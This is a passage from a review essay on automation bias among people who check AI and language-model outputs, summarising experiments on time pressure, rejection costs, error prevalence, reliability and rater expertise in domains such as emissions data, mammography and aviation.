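In the 38 cases of automation bias, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes the bias more severe. But each average comes from only 19 widely scattered cases, so the difference could well be due to chance.

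Greater reliance may even have been sensible. When experts worked alone, the countdown increased their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points. With the AI, their error went from 11.7 to 12.2, which was not a significant difference. People whose judgement gets worse under pressure have more to gain from advice that pressure doesn't affect. An experiment would show that time pressure strengthens automation bias only if people relied on the aid more than their loss of accuracy justified.

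Earlier findings on time pressure also conflict. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people depended more on automation when time was short and another in which they depended on it less. They add that pathologists usually feel pressure from the number of cases waiting and seldom from a time limit on each case. Raters with a daily quota are in the same position. Unlike raters with a time limit on each item, they can use time saved on easy items for hard ones, but they can also meet the quota by reading everything less carefully.

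Extra time is not enough if people can't use it well. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, freelancers researched each question for about 20 minutes and still did no better than they would have by accepting every GPT-4 answer.

### When rejecting means more work

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) varied the work that followed a rejection. They showed 2,784 online workers in the United States ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions, each with an emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it. Participants rated each figure directly, marking it as correct or incorrect.

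The researchers had written the values by hand, imitating mistakes that language models had made on similar tables. This let them control every error, and experts had already established the right values. They randomly varied three features of the task:

- Half of the participants had to type the correct value whenever they marked one as incorrect, while the others only had to mark it.
- The AI's first three values were either all right or all wrong.
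- Half of the participants could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of a payment of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Beck and colleagues scored only the last seven tables, which were the same for everyone and contained four wrong values and three right ones.

The bonus made no meaningful difference. It may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or people may already have been doing their best. The first three values had no clear effect on later verdicts either, even though some participants had just seen the AI fail three times in a row.

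Participants who had to type a correction when they rejected a value rejected fewer wrong values, but also fewer right ones. The extra effort seems to have raised their criterion for rejecting, so that they wanted to be surer a value was wrong first. Beck and colleagues had predicted the drop in corrections from research on surveys, where people learn which answers bring follow-up questions and start avoiding them.

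The effect on overall accuracy is less clear. In the raw comparison, participants who had to type corrections were right 68% of the time, against 66% for the others, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.028). They missed more errors but also made fewer false rejections. With four wrong values and three right ones, a 4-point fall in the false-rejection rate offsets a 3-point fall in the catch rate, and any larger fall in false rejections raises accuracy. The gain was tiny, about one extra correct verdict for every seven people.

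The requirement no longer had a significant effect on accuracy in a regression that adjusted for sex, ethnicity, age, attitudes to AI and time spent on the task. It still reduced both corrections and false rejections. Adjusting for time is questionable here, because typing corrections takes time and slower participants were more accurate in the same regression. If the requirement helped people partly by slowing them down, the adjustment would hide some of that benefit. Alternatively, the raw difference may have been a fluke, since the researchers compared several outcomes for each manipulation. Either way, the experiment gives no good reason to think that the requirement made people less accurate overall.

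A rating project may still have good reason not to require raters to correct the values they reject. More than half of the values scored in the study by Beck and colleagues were wrong, whereas most models that people use today are right far more often. With mostly right outputs, fewer false rejections would raise accuracy further, so the requirement would look like an improvement even as raters missed more of the errors they were hired to find. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the values and another correct those that the first group rejects. A project could also make accepting an output equally demanding, for example by asking raters for the line in the source that supports it, though this would slow down every verdict.

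### Which errors people caught

The kind of mistake made far more difference than anything the researchers varied.

| What was wrong with the AI's value | Share of participants who rejected it |
|---|---|
| Altered digits | 82% |
| Taken from the wrong year or scope | About 77% |
| Broke the rules for what counts as a valid value | 31% |

To catch an altered digit, participants only had to notice that the number was not in the table. To catch a value from the wrong year, which did appear in the table, they also had to check the row and column headings. The hardest errors required them to apply the rules at the bottom of the screen, such as the rule that a figure must cover the whole company. The interface and pay were the same for all these checks, and participants had no second task. The low catch rate for rule errors therefore fits the idea that complex checks lead people to accept the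 machine's output.

Another table in the experiment makes this explanation less convincing. The AI gave the correct value for the technology company BlackBerry, but to see why it was correct, participants had to know that companies can calculate their Scope 2 emissions in two ways. Only 21% accepted the value. Most would have accepted it if they had deferred to the AI whenever the rules got difficult. They seem to have trusted their own reading of the table instead, which led them to reject a correct value here after accepting a wrong one in the other table.

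Difficult checks made people less accurate, but not necessarily more deferential. Beck and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their study had no group that extracted the values without the AI's suggestions, so the catch rates don't show how many of the missed errors the AI caused.

People also spent about as long on wrong values (54 seconds on average) as on right ones (55 seconds).

### A wrong answer that nobody questioned

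In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 online workers to imagine running a delivery service and to choose the better SUV from each of five pairs. The better vehicle had more cargo space for its length. Some participants worked without a language model, using an ordinary search engine, while others used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that answered questions directly. The last pair included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, for which the model tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, making the roomier vehicle look like the smaller one.

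On the first four pairs, the two groups were about equally accurate, at 92% with ordinary search and 95% with the model. People using the model took an average of 1.6 minutes per choice, while those using ordinary search took 3.4. On the last pair, 93% of people using ordinary search chose correctly, compared with 47% of those using the model.

Of the 51 people with the model, 27 received a wrong answer. None of them caught the mistake, and all 27 chose the wrong vehicle. The other 24 (47%) received accurate answers and chose correctly. Whether people got an accurate answer depended partly on how they asked. Most of those who made a single query and got a wrong answer had pasted in the whole question, while those who got a right answer with one query tended to have put it in their own words. Everyone who made four or more queries got accurate answers. Nobody who received a wrong answer asked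 again about one of the vehicles or measurements. Afterwards, both groups rated their results as about equally reliable.

The participants had no competing task, and the evidence was not hard to understand, since almost everyone who used ordinary search found the right measurements. The last pair was harder than the others only for the model, so verification complexity, in the sense of difficult reasoning, explains little. It seems more likely that the effort of checking mattered, because a full check would have meant doing the search that the tool had just saved them, and nothing in the answer gave them a reason to. The model's good record on the first four pairs may also have reassured them.

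In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues gave people a reason to check. All 120 participants used GPT-3, an earlier model, to make three choices. The last choice was again likely to produce a mistake. One group saw plain answers. A second saw a number highlighted in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less when generating it. A third also saw green highlights on the more probable numbers.

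On the last choice, 26% of people with plain answers were right, compared with 53% of those who saw red highlights and 58% of those who saw both colours. The highlights helped mainly by prompting people to ask again. In the groups with highlights, 24 people began the second choice, where the answer was usually right, by asking for the whole comparison, and they made 5 useful follow-up queries. On the third choice, 31 people began this way and made 15. In the group with plain answers, 19 people began this way on both choices, and only two followed up on either.

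This is good evidence that many people will check when they know where to look. But the researchers designed the task so that both the highlights and the follow-up queries would be useful. They gave the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query of the last choice. Its mistakes therefore tended to appear in red, and a second query was likely to return the right number. Neither is assured in ordinary use, because a model can give a wrong number a high probability and repeat it when asked again. Even in these favourable conditions, more than 40% of people with highlights chose the wrong vehicle.

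### How a long answer creates its own load

Competing tasks are a poor explanation for most of these results. The people who checked emissions values and compared SUVs had only one task, as did Recchia and colleagues' freelancers, and they still accepted many wrong answers. A second task could make this over-reliance worse, but none of these experiments tested that.

The difficulty of checking explains more, if that includes the difficulty of knowing what to check. Participants missed most of the rule errors in the emissions tables because applying the rules took knowledge and reasoning they lacked. They missed the cargo-space error, which was simple to check, because they had no reason to suspect that number more than any other. Someone who fully understands the rules can still miss an error they have no reason to look for, and highlighting a number does little to help someone who can't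 tell whether it is right.

Competing tasks and hard checks are also harder to tell apart when the output is long. Suppose an answer makes 20 factual claims, one of which is wrong, and each takes two minutes to look up. A rater with ten minutes can check five of them and, picking at random, has a 25% chance of finding the error. If the answer made only five claims, the rater could check them all and would find it. Each check is equally hard in both cases and the rater has no other task, but in the longer answer, checking one claim leaves too little time to check all the others. Parasuraman and Manzey's idea of competition for attention may therefore apply within a single text, although their account concerns people dividing their attention between tasks.

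Raters don't choose which claims to check at random. The medical students opened the page on the dangerous drug about as often when it was one of eight drugs as when it was one of three. They had some training in which drugs tend to cause problems, and a rater who knows a subject may likewise check the doubtful claims first, though this works only if the wrong claims look more doubtful than the right ones.

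The way an answer presents information can also add load. In *Precision Proactivity*, Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 34 finance professionals who used GPT-4o to value a company. They used the transcripts to estimate two kinds of load at each step. Intrinsic load comes from the complexity of the task. Extraneous load comes from poor presentation, such as jumping between topics or bringing in material that doesn't fit the conversation so far. Both were associated with lower-quality work, but the association was about three times as strong for extraneous load. The strongest predictor of a decline was the model itself switching to a different part of the task.

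Lepine and colleagues also found a correlation between higher extraneous load and professionals using more of the model's content in their reports. People who feel overwhelmed may stop checking and copy what they are given. But the researchers did not assign professionals to confusing or clear conversations, so a difficult part of the valuation could have produced both a messy conversation and more borrowing. The load figures are estimates from the text, not measurements of what people felt, and the measure of borrowing doesn't show whether someone verified a sentence before using it. Using more of the model's content was also associated with better work, so much of the borrowing may have been sensible.

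If the load comes from the answer, relieving raters of their other duties won't remove it. Shorter answers would help, as would dividing a long one among several raters or pointing each rater to the claims that most need checking. However, raters pointed to some claims may miss errors in the others. Suppose a tool highlights five of the 20 claims and includes the wrong one 80% of the time. A rater who checks those five will find the error 80% of the time, up from 25%. But when the tool doesn't highlight the error, the rater's chance of finding it drops from 25% to zero, because they spend all ten minutes on the highlighted claims. The developers who concentrated on the lines mentioned in a language model's code review behaved similarly.

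## How often the system is right

An aid that is right 90% of the time might fail on roughly every tenth case for years, or work perfectly for nine weeks and then fail for a week. Its errors might come early, while people are forming an opinion of it, or long after they have stopped checking. Psychologists have therefore studied average reliability separately from changes in reliability over time and the order in which errors appear. Other studies, mostly of people searching images, cover what happens when the thing they are looking for is rare.

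For assisted raters, the model's reliability determines how many outputs are wrong, and the LLM judge's reliability determines how often the advice about those outputs is wrong. If the model is right 95% of the time and the judge 80%, a rater sees a wrong output on one item in 20 but bad advice on one item in five. Direct rating involves no judge, so higher reliability means only that wrong outputs are rarer.

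### The level at which an aid stops helping

Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled earlier experiments on aids that diagnose problems or give warnings. They found that people did worse with an aid than without it when its reliability was below about 70%. A bad aid can't hurt someone who ignores it, so participants must have kept following theirs. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* also reports that people may keep depending on an aid after its reliability drops below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it. When an aid is more reliable than its user, the user usually does better with it than alone, but worse than if they always followed it. Recchia and colleagues found the same pattern among people who questioned GPT-3.5.

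The 70% figure is an average over particular tasks and shouldn't be treated as a constant, because how often an aid must be right to help depends on how well people do without it. At the error rates in Skitka's flight task, for example, the aid would have stopped helping if its accuracy had fallen to about 80%.

Overall reliability also obscures the difference between how often an aid is right when it raises an alert and how often it is right when it doesn't. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and an LLM judge flags 40 of the wrong ones and 60 of the right ones. The judge is correct on 930 outputs, or 93%, but only 40% of the outputs it flags are wrong, while almost 99% of those it doesn't flag are right. A rater who learns this will check the flagged outputs closely and accept the rest without reading them. The rater then has 900 fewer outputs to read but misses the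 10 errors that the judge missed.

People seem to learn separately how often a system's alerts are correct and how often its silences are. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined earlier experiments and found that people were more likely to accept alerts without checking them when a larger share of the alerts were correct, and the same was true of silences. They also cross-checked less as accuracy rose. This decline was steeper for silences than for alerts (slopes of −0.90 and −0.52), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). In Schuler's own experiments, participants looked for threats in images while steering a marker on another display. They gave up some accuracy on the threats to spend more attention on the steering, which suggests that part of what looks like neglect is a choice about where effort is most useful.

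### Steady and changing reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested whether changes in reliability keep people alert. In four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulator, forty people steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some people, either low or high, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at spotting the malfunctions it missed than people whose routine varied.

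Some people used a routine whose reliability was constant but low, so frequent failures don't seem to be enough to keep people watching. Changes in reliability may matter more, perhaps because they stop people from settling on a fixed amount of checking. Singh, Tiwari and Singh later tested 120 non-pilots in a similar simulation and found that constantly high reliability increased complacency.

Language models are rarely constant in this sense. A rater may see ten good answers about history followed by three bad ones about tax. This variation may not protect the rater as the alternating routine did, because people in the simulator could see a missed malfunction on their displays, while a rater who doesn't notice that the tax answers are wrong experiences a model that is steadily right. Competing tasks, which Parasuraman and Manzey emphasize, also matter here. In the 1993 experiments, varying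 reliability had no effect when monitoring was the only task, and people detected failures very efficiently either way.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, studied reliability closer to that of real aircraft systems. In two studies, people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. The studies also tested whether participants would detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic reliability severely impaired monitoring, and people got worse as they gained experience with the system. Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, appears to cover the same work and adds that people who reported more trust in automation and used it more often were poorer monitors. Trust may not have caused the poor monitoring, since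 higher reliability raised trust and could also have reduced checking in some other way.

The decline with experience could also occur in rating projects that last for months, and most experiments with language models may be too short to show it, since they take an hour or less. People may have stopped watching because they had come to trust the automation, or they may have missed the failure because it was rare, as people do even when no machine is helping them.

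### Missing what is rare

People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. Prevalence is the share of items that contain a target, such as the share of scans that show a tumour. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment by Jeremy Wolfe's group that drew psychologists' attention to the effect. When the researchers reduced prevalence from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists radiologists, airport security officers and drivers among those affected.

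Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. Observers demanded much more evidence before reporting a target, with their criterion rising by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not change reliably. The true shift in criterion may be somewhat smaller, because smaller studies tended to report more extreme results and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

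The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which teaches people to expect nothing. Without feedback, the effect can reverse in some tasks. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items along a continuum and, as one category became rarer, began to put borderline items into it. In image searches, removing feedback weakened the usual effect but did not reliably reverse it.

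Either pattern could occur among raters, who often get little feedback. As a model improves, raters might come to expect good answers and let more errors through. Or they might start rejecting answers for small faults they used to ignore, which would make the better model look no better than the old one. To detect the second problem, a project could mix some old outputs into the new batch and check whether raters still give them the same verdicts.

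### When catching fewer errors is the best policy

Raising the criterion for rejecting an output can be reasonable when errors are rare. If a missed error is as bad as a false rejection, the rater should reject an output whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right. When 10% of outputs are wrong, the odds before reading are 9 to 1 that an output is right, so the rater needs evidence that is more than nine times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one.

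The bell curves from the signal detection framework show where that point lies. At the midpoint between the two peaks, the evidence is equally likely to come from either kind of output. At a distance *x* above the midpoint, it is e^(*d′x*) times as likely to come from a wrong one. If *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, the best criterion is therefore

*x* = ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*] / *d′*.

For *p* = 0.10, this is ln(9)/1.5, or 1.46. The rater catches only the 24% of wrong outputs that lie above this point.

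| Outputs that are wrong | Best criterion | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | Correct verdicts | Correct if rater accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 77% | 23% | 77.3% | 50% |
| 10% | +1.46 | 24% | 1.3% | 91.2% | 90% |
| 2% | +2.59 | 3% | 0.04% | 98.02% | 98% |

The rater in the last row catches fewer than one of the 20 errors in 1,000 outputs. A rater who kept the criterion from the first row would catch about 15 of them but would also reject about 222 of the 980 good outputs. The break-even condition applies here too, except that the rater can now choose how strict to be.

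A falling catch rate therefore doesn't by itself prove automation bias. The rater in the table is equally perceptive in every row and gets no advice from a machine. To show bias, researchers also need evidence such as a drop in sensitivity, or a criterion higher than the consequences of misses and false alarms justify. If they compare people with and without an LLM judge's advice, both groups must rate outputs with the same error rate.

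The result in this example depends heavily on treating a missed error and a false rejection as equally bad. If a missed error is 49 times as bad, the best criterion at an error rate of 2% returns to zero, and the rater should catch 77% of errors again. Raters can't make this adjustment unless someone tells them how bad each mistake is, and telling them only to "be accurate" in effect asks them to let rare errors through.

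The example also suggests that the share of errors caught in experiments may not carry over to ordinary work. Most of the outputs that Beck and colleagues scored were wrong, as were most in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. Raters who see one error in 50 items may well catch a smaller share than the participants did, even if they read just as carefully.

### Changing the error rate that people see

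Although an organisation usually can't control how many errors occur in its data, it can choose how many appear among the test items it uses to check its workers. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) used DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images, to test the effect of this choice. Without AI advice, the 290 participants looked for blast cells, which the task treated as cancerous, among images of white blood cells.

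A third of the images were test items, which came with feedback and determined the prizes. The researchers wanted labels for the other two thirds, 20% of which showed blast cells for every group. Blast cells appeared in 20% of the test items for half of the groups and in 50% for the others. The researchers also had some participants answer yes or no and others give a probability.

When blast cells were as rare among the test items as among the rest, participants missed about 35–40% of the blast cells in the unlabelled images and raised false alarms on about 10–15% of the other cells. When half the test items showed blast cells, participants missed fewer blast cells and raised more false alarms. Feedback may not fully explain the change, because the balanced test items also raised the share of blast cells among all the images participants saw from 20% to 30%. Participants were also competing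 for prizes on the test items, so they had reason to say yes more readily when half of those items showed blast cells.

It isn't clear that the participants who missed more were biased. At the middle of each range, their sensitivity was about 1.5 and their criterion about +0.42. With that sensitivity and a prevalence of 20%, the criterion that gives the most correct answers is about +0.94, which means missing about 58% of the blast cells. By this rough calculation, participants missed fewer blast cells than they would have with the best strategy for the contest. Epping and colleagues also adjusted each person's stated probabilities to fit the true answers on that person's test items. The adjustment raised misses to 58% and cut false alarms to about 3%, close to what the formula predicts. They describe this as a more extreme prevalence effect, but accurate probabilities should also produce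 it when misses and false alarms count equally.

Combining people's answers worked much better when they gave probabilities. Crowds of nine who answered yes or no missed 28% of blast cells. When Epping and colleagues averaged nine people's adjusted probabilities and then adjusted the average in the same way, misses fell to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. Averaging keeps the doubts of people who lean towards "no", which a vote discards. If nine raters each think an answer is 40% likely to be wrong, they will all accept it, but someone who knows how often answers with that average have been wrong in the past might rightly reject it. In an earlier laboratory experiment that the same paper reanalyses, where only 10% of images showed blast cells, individuals missed 51.1% of them and majorities of seven missed even more.

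Image models that the researchers trained on the yes-or-no labels also learned the labels' errors, missing 24% of blast cells, only slightly fewer than the labels did.

For raters of text, the closest equivalent would be to plant more faulty outputs among the test items. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets in images. Only inserting bursts of trials with common targets and feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test cases into mammogram reading was no better at catching cancers than having two people read each scan. No one has tested whether planted errors would shift raters' criterion for text in the same way, and judging a long answer may take half an hour, compared with seconds for a blood cell.

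### Do early errors leave a lasting impression?

People who see the same errors in a different order can form different opinions of a system. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed 116 people the same 40 pictures of insects and similar animals, each with a label that supposedly came from an AI. Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong. Some participants saw all the right labels first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. They rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7 after every five pictures.

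Among people who had studied entomology for at least a year, trust depended on whether they saw the system's errors or its correct labels first. Those who saw the errors first trusted the system less on average than any other group. Those who saw the correct labels first began with more trust, then lost some of it when they saw the errors. Novices relied on the system too much in either order, because they often couldn't tell that a label was wrong.

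Beck and colleagues expected a similar effect in their experiment with emissions tables, but whether the AI's first three values were all right or all wrong had no clear effect on what participants did next. They had reasoned that attention is highest at the start of a task and that three repetitions can be enough to form an opinion. They also cited a later experiment by Nourani's group in which people relied on a system more, and made more mistakes, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. Other researchers have used the same sequence with mammography readers, who first saw only correct advice.

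The experiment had 2,784 participants, so a substantial effect would probably have shown up. The results may differ because three items are a much weaker manipulation than about 20, or because Nourani and colleagues measured trust while Beck and colleagues measured verdicts. A person can distrust a system and still accept a value after finding it in the table.

Early impressions may also fade. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) reanalysed experiments in which students classified ships with an aid whose reliability changed without warning. After classifying each ship, the students learned whether the aid had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. Their estimates lagged behind the true changes and depended heavily on the aid's most recent performance.

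In the model that fitted best, a person keeps two estimates of how often the aid is right. After each case, both estimates move some fraction of the way towards the latest outcome, which counts as 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. The fraction is around 0.03 for the slow estimate and was often around 0.35 for the fast one. The person uses the slow estimate unless the two differ by too much, which suggests that something has changed.

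Two people start with the same opinion, then one sees three correct values and the other sees three wrong ones. Under the slow rule, their estimates then differ by only 9 percentage points. Under the fast rule, they differ by 73 points, but the gap shrinks to 8 after both people see the same five additional values. Early errors would therefore have either a small effect or a brief one. This fits less well with the experts in Nourani and colleagues' study, whose distrust persisted, but they had seen 21 errors in a row.

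The explanation also assumes that people know when the aid is wrong. Strickland and colleagues' students learned this from feedback, whereas people who check a table must find out for themselves. Beck and colleagues' participants missed many errors, so some of those who saw three wrong values may have thought that at least one was right. They would then resemble Nourani and colleagues' novices, for whom the order made little difference. Missed errors and the small number of early items together seem the most likely explanation. An experimenter could test whether participants missed the errors by telling half of them, after each of the first three values, whether it was correct. If early errors then affected later verdicts only in that half, the others had probably failed to notice them.

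### Errors and the willingness to use a model

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by a generative tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. The researchers varied how many attempts failed (one, three or five) and whether the failures were on the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 each time it succeeded.

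People bid an average of $0.27 for a chance to use the tool after seeing it make one error, $0.24 after three errors and $0.21 after five. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate they had seen, that chance would be worth $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25 respectively, so bids fell by only 6 cents while the value fell by 20. Participants had to write the instructions themselves, so some may have bid low because they doubted their own ability, regardless of the tool's record.

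Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because earlier studies had found that people judge a system as less accurate when it fails at something easy. Average bids were $0.23 after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones, not a significant difference. The researchers suggest that people may tolerate a tool that fails in unexpected places as long as they can learn where it fails. Participants in this study could learn this because they saw the diagrams in order of difficulty and then a summary of the results.

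Bids measure how willing people are to use a tool, not how well they catch its errors. Someone who bids $0.21 might still check the tool's diagrams less carefully than someone who bids $0.27. Participants also knew which of the ten attempts had failed, whereas a rater's view of a model's reliability depends on the errors the rater notices. A careless rater can therefore think highly of a poor model.

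### One figure for a model that varies

Even when known exactly, a language model's overall reliability is a poor guide to any single answer. For example, Jain and colleagues' fact-checker was right on 60.5% of the sentences where its confidence was lowest, but on about 92% of the rest. A rater who relied on its average accuracy would trust it far too much on the first group and slightly too little on the second.

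An engineer can often say in advance when an instrument will be unreliable, for example in icing conditions. How hard a task seems to people is a weak guide to whether a language model will get it right. Anthis and colleagues note that models can summarise vast amounts of text yet fail to count the letters in common words or to solve a riddle once someone rephrases it. They also cite evidence that people who watch an AI perform one task often can't predict how it will do on another. In Spatharioti and colleagues' experiment, the model could give a right or a wrong figure for the same car depending on how people worded the question. A reliability figure that a developer measures with carefully written prompts might therefore not apply to the hurried ones that users type.

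Reliability also depends on whether the rater judges single claims or whole answers. If an answer makes 20 claims and each is right 98% of the time, independently of the others, only 67% of answers will be free of errors. That share will be higher if wrong claims cluster in the same answers. Because errors are rarer per claim than per answer, the prevalence effect could also differ between the two tasks. In this example, a rater who checks claim by claim finds an error once in 50 checks and may come to expect none, even though a third of the answers should be rejected.

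Some errors also matter more than others. If a patient summary states 19 facts correctly and gets the warfarin dose wrong, it is 95% accurate by a count of facts, but nobody should use it. A summary that instead misspells three street names is less accurate by the same count but much safer. An alarm that fails to sound has failed completely, so its reliability is easy to measure. For a long answer, someone first has to decide which errors make the whole answer wrong, and two projects that decide differently could publish very different reliability figures for the same model.

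## Expertise, training and attitudes to AI

Two raters can review the same model outputs and catch very different numbers of errors. One may know more about the subject, have worked longer with the aid, have been trained about automation bias, or have a lower opinion of AI. Studies often fail to separate these differences. A cardiologist who has never used a chatbot, for example, may know far more about the heart than someone who has rated chatbot answers for two years, but has no practice with the aid.

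Subject knowledge should raise a rater's sensitivity to errors, because someone who knows the usual doses of warfarin can see that a figure looks odd. A low opinion of AI might only make a rater quicker to reject outputs, which would lower the criterion. Practice with an aid could help or harm, since it may teach people where the aid fails or that checking is a waste of time.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

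In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 were all correct, which gave the system a good reputation, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

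| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. So a hospital that tested its radiologists mainly on cases its AI gets right would see little reason to prefer the senior ones.

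Accepting every suggestion on the last 40 mammograms would have given the right answer on 70% of them. At the rates in the table, the inexperienced radiologists would have been right on about 62%, the moderately experienced on 64% and the very experienced on 71%, so only the very experienced would have matched accepting every suggestion.

The drop from 80% to 20% overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because it compares them with correct suggestions rather than with radiologists working alone. The estimate for the most experienced group comes from only five people, and the true average for such radiologists could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 57%. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that real systems err far less often than this one did, and that no patient depended on the readings. Still, the most experienced group did significantly worse with wrong suggestions, so their long experience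 did not fully protect them.

### Junior and senior residents judging written cases

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Atman, Uludag and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment that used written descriptions instead of images, which makes it closer to the work of text raters. ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote 15 breast-imaging cases, and two radiologists corrected them and decided the correct answers. Each case had two versions, one with an AI estimate of cancer risk that fitted the case and one with an estimate that was wrong by at least 33 percentage points. Twenty radiology residents each saw one version of every case and recommended a next step, such as a biopsy or a routine screening a year later.

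The 10 residents in their first three years chose the right action in 77.3% of cases when the AI's risk estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. The 10 senior residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, scored 90.7% and 89.3%. In cancer cases where the AI put the risk too low, the junior residents' accuracy fell from 92% to 48%, while the senior residents' accuracy did not fall.

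The senior residents also recognised the bad estimates. They rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5, with a median of 1 for the wrong estimates and 5 for the right ones. The junior residents' medians were 3 and 4, so they had some suspicion of the wrong estimates but often followed them anyway.

Residents with at most five years of training resisted bad advice better than radiologists with 15 years of experience. The most likely reason is that the residents' evidence was easier to use. A person reading a mammogram has to find the suspicious features before judging them, whereas the written cases already described these features, and a resident only needed to know what they meant. The planted errors were also large. If so, knowledge protects people best when they can see the evidence that contradicts the advice. Like the senior residents, a lawyer who reads a model's memo beside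 the contract clause it misstates would be better placed to catch the error than one who must search 200 pages for the clause.

Deference to the AI does not explain all of the junior residents' errors, because even when its estimate was right, they put only 44% of the cancer cases in the correct BI-RADS group. This experiment, too, had no group that worked without the AI. Senior residents differed from junior ones in both general experience and the breast-imaging rotation, and a project choosing raters might want to know which difference mattered.

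### Experts doing their own work

Researchers disagree about whether people show automation bias when they use explainable AI, which gives reasons for its recommendations. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) suggest that this disagreement comes largely from differences in the studies' participants and tasks.

Four of the studies Ziadeh and Knoche collected found no automation bias, and all four had experts doing tasks from their own field. Of the studies that did find it, five recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to make judgements in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two gave people with relevant training a task that was not part of their work, such as having medical students label articles by topic. Three had experts do realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of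 bias. Ziadeh and Knoche count nine studies that found bias, although these groups add up to ten.

They think the crowd workers mostly lacked a reason to make an effort. That may be right, but the groups of studies differ in several ways. The experts knew more, cared more about the result and were not trying to finish as many small tasks as possible. Most of the studies that found bias also asked people to predict the future, which is harder than checking a fact about the present. Counting studies also gives a small experiment as much weight as a large one, even though a small one can easily miss a real effect.

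The mammogram experiment doesn't fit the pattern well, because reading mammograms is radiologists' own work and the effect was still very large. The readings had no consequences, however, so experts' stake in the outcome may protect them at work more than their knowledge does.

Paid raters fall between the two groups. Their job is to judge outputs, but often on subjects outside their own field. A nurse who rates answers about medication has knowledge that a crowd worker lacks, but neither will meet a patient who acts on the answer. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having nurses and crowd workers rate the same answers, and telling half of each group that real patients would receive the answers they approved.

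### Long practice with an aid

Professional pilots followed bad advice in the earliest experiments. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulation by Mosier's group in which a checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots using an automated checklist, 75% complied, compared with 25% of those using a traditional one. The paper also reports that experienced pilots made more omission errors than less experienced ones in a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues.

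That result appears to contradict the evidence from radiology, perhaps because experience means something different in the two fields. A pilot with thousands of hours knows more about flying, but has also spent many of those hours using automation that announced nearly every important event. The extra knowledge should help when the aid gives a wrong instruction, because the pilot can see that it makes no sense. It helps less when the aid gives no instruction, and an experienced pilot may have a stronger habit of waiting for one. This explanation fits the findings of both fields, but no experiment has tested it by varying flying experience and practice with automation separately.

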